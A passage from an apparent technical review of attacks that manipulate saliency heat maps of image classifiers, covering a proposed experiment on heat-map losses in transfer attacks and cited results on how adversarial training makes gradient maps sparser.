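A heat-map loss can be useful to an attacker even if moving the heat map doesn't cause the misclassification. For example, the loss could transfer well because its gradient depends less on quirks of the surrogate model. Sarpong and Commey point out that gradient-based maps measure associations and support causal conclusions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. The maps can still guide an attacker's search, where a good correlate can be enough.

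How useful the direction is depends on how it relates to the direction that changes the output. For a model with one layer, $F(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient map by about

$$g''(w \cdot x)\,(w \cdot \delta)\, w .$$

Under a cap on each pixel, $\delta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes the heat map as much as possible. Up to its sign, this is also the FGSM step, so attacking the map is equivalent to attacking the output. In deeper networks, the two attacks can differ. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the map most and the direction that changes the output most on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and report that the two can be orthogonal. A heat-map loss adds nothing if the directions coincide, and if they are orthogonal, it uses the perturbation budget to change only the map. It can be useful only when the angle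 is between these extremes.

The following experiment would separate the two explanations:

1. Make adversarial images of the same photographs on one surrogate, with the same budget, using cross-entropy for one set and a heat-map loss for the other.
2. Stop each run when the overlap with the clean map falls to a fixed value, such as 0.3. Draw both maps for the original class, so that a change of label doesn't count as movement.
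3. Keep only pairs in which the surrogate is about equally confident in its wrong answer.
4. Compare the success rates on several victim models.

If the movement itself causes the transfer, the two sets should do about equally well. If the heat-map set does better with the same movement, its advantage must come from the direction of its gradient.

A useful third set of images would be made by combining cross-entropy with ADV²'s term for preserving the heat map. If those images transferred as well as ordinary ones, moving the surrogate's map would be unnecessary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't test this, since they attacked each network directly and measured transfer only between heat-map methods. The AoA comparisons don't settle it either. The log-boundary loss without cross-entropy beat PGD on all seven victims, but the two attacks weren't matched for how much they moved the map.

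### Heat maps of adversarially trained models

Adversarial training changes a network's gradient maps as well as the labels it predicts. Ordinary networks have noisy maps that bear little relation to the image. According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), the maps of robust networks follow the image's visible structure, regardless of how the networks became robust.

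Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured the change on three datasets: small pictures of clothing (FMNIST), CIFAR-10, and a ten-class subset of ImageNet (ImageNette). The Gini index is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly everything. Output instability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, so a higher value means that the map moves more for the same change in output. Each cell goes from ordinary to adversarial training:

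| Dataset | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gini index | Output instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 9.5 → 67.7 | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.8 → 54.3 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| ImageNette | 1.6 → 12.2 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 |

The maps became sparser, and they changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the image. Sparsity barely increased on ImageNette, where the training produced little robustness. On all three datasets, the maps became less stable relative to the output.

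The sparsity has a simple explanation in the linear case. With a cap of $\epsilon$ on each pixel, the worst perturbation changes a score $w \cdot x$ by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$. Training against it acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which is known to push many weights to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks trained on an objective closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks, the trained networks approach an optimal classifier that balances small gradients, measured by the sum of their absolute values, against low complexity.

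In a transfer attack, an ordinary surrogate's noisy map is therefore probably a poor guide to a robust victim's sparse one. An attacker with full access to the robust model has the right map, but small changes to the image do little to move it, and even when it moves, the output may hardly change.

Robust networks can also misclassify images while their heat maps stay in place. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) describes a robust classifier that learns new classes from a few examples. As the perturbation budget rose from 0.05 to 0.15, its accuracy fell, but its Grad-CAM maps mostly stayed on the same part of the object. The evidence is a handful of selected images.

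AoA's results on adversarially trained victims only partly fit this explanation. AoA gained less than one point over cross-entropy on the ResNeXt-101 with denoising blocks, as expected if the surrogate's and victim's heat maps don't match, but it gained 22 points on the adversarially trained Inception-v3. All of its surrogates were ordinary networks. Repeating the test with an adversarially trained surrogate, whose map should be closer to the victim's, would show whether the mismatch limits the attack.
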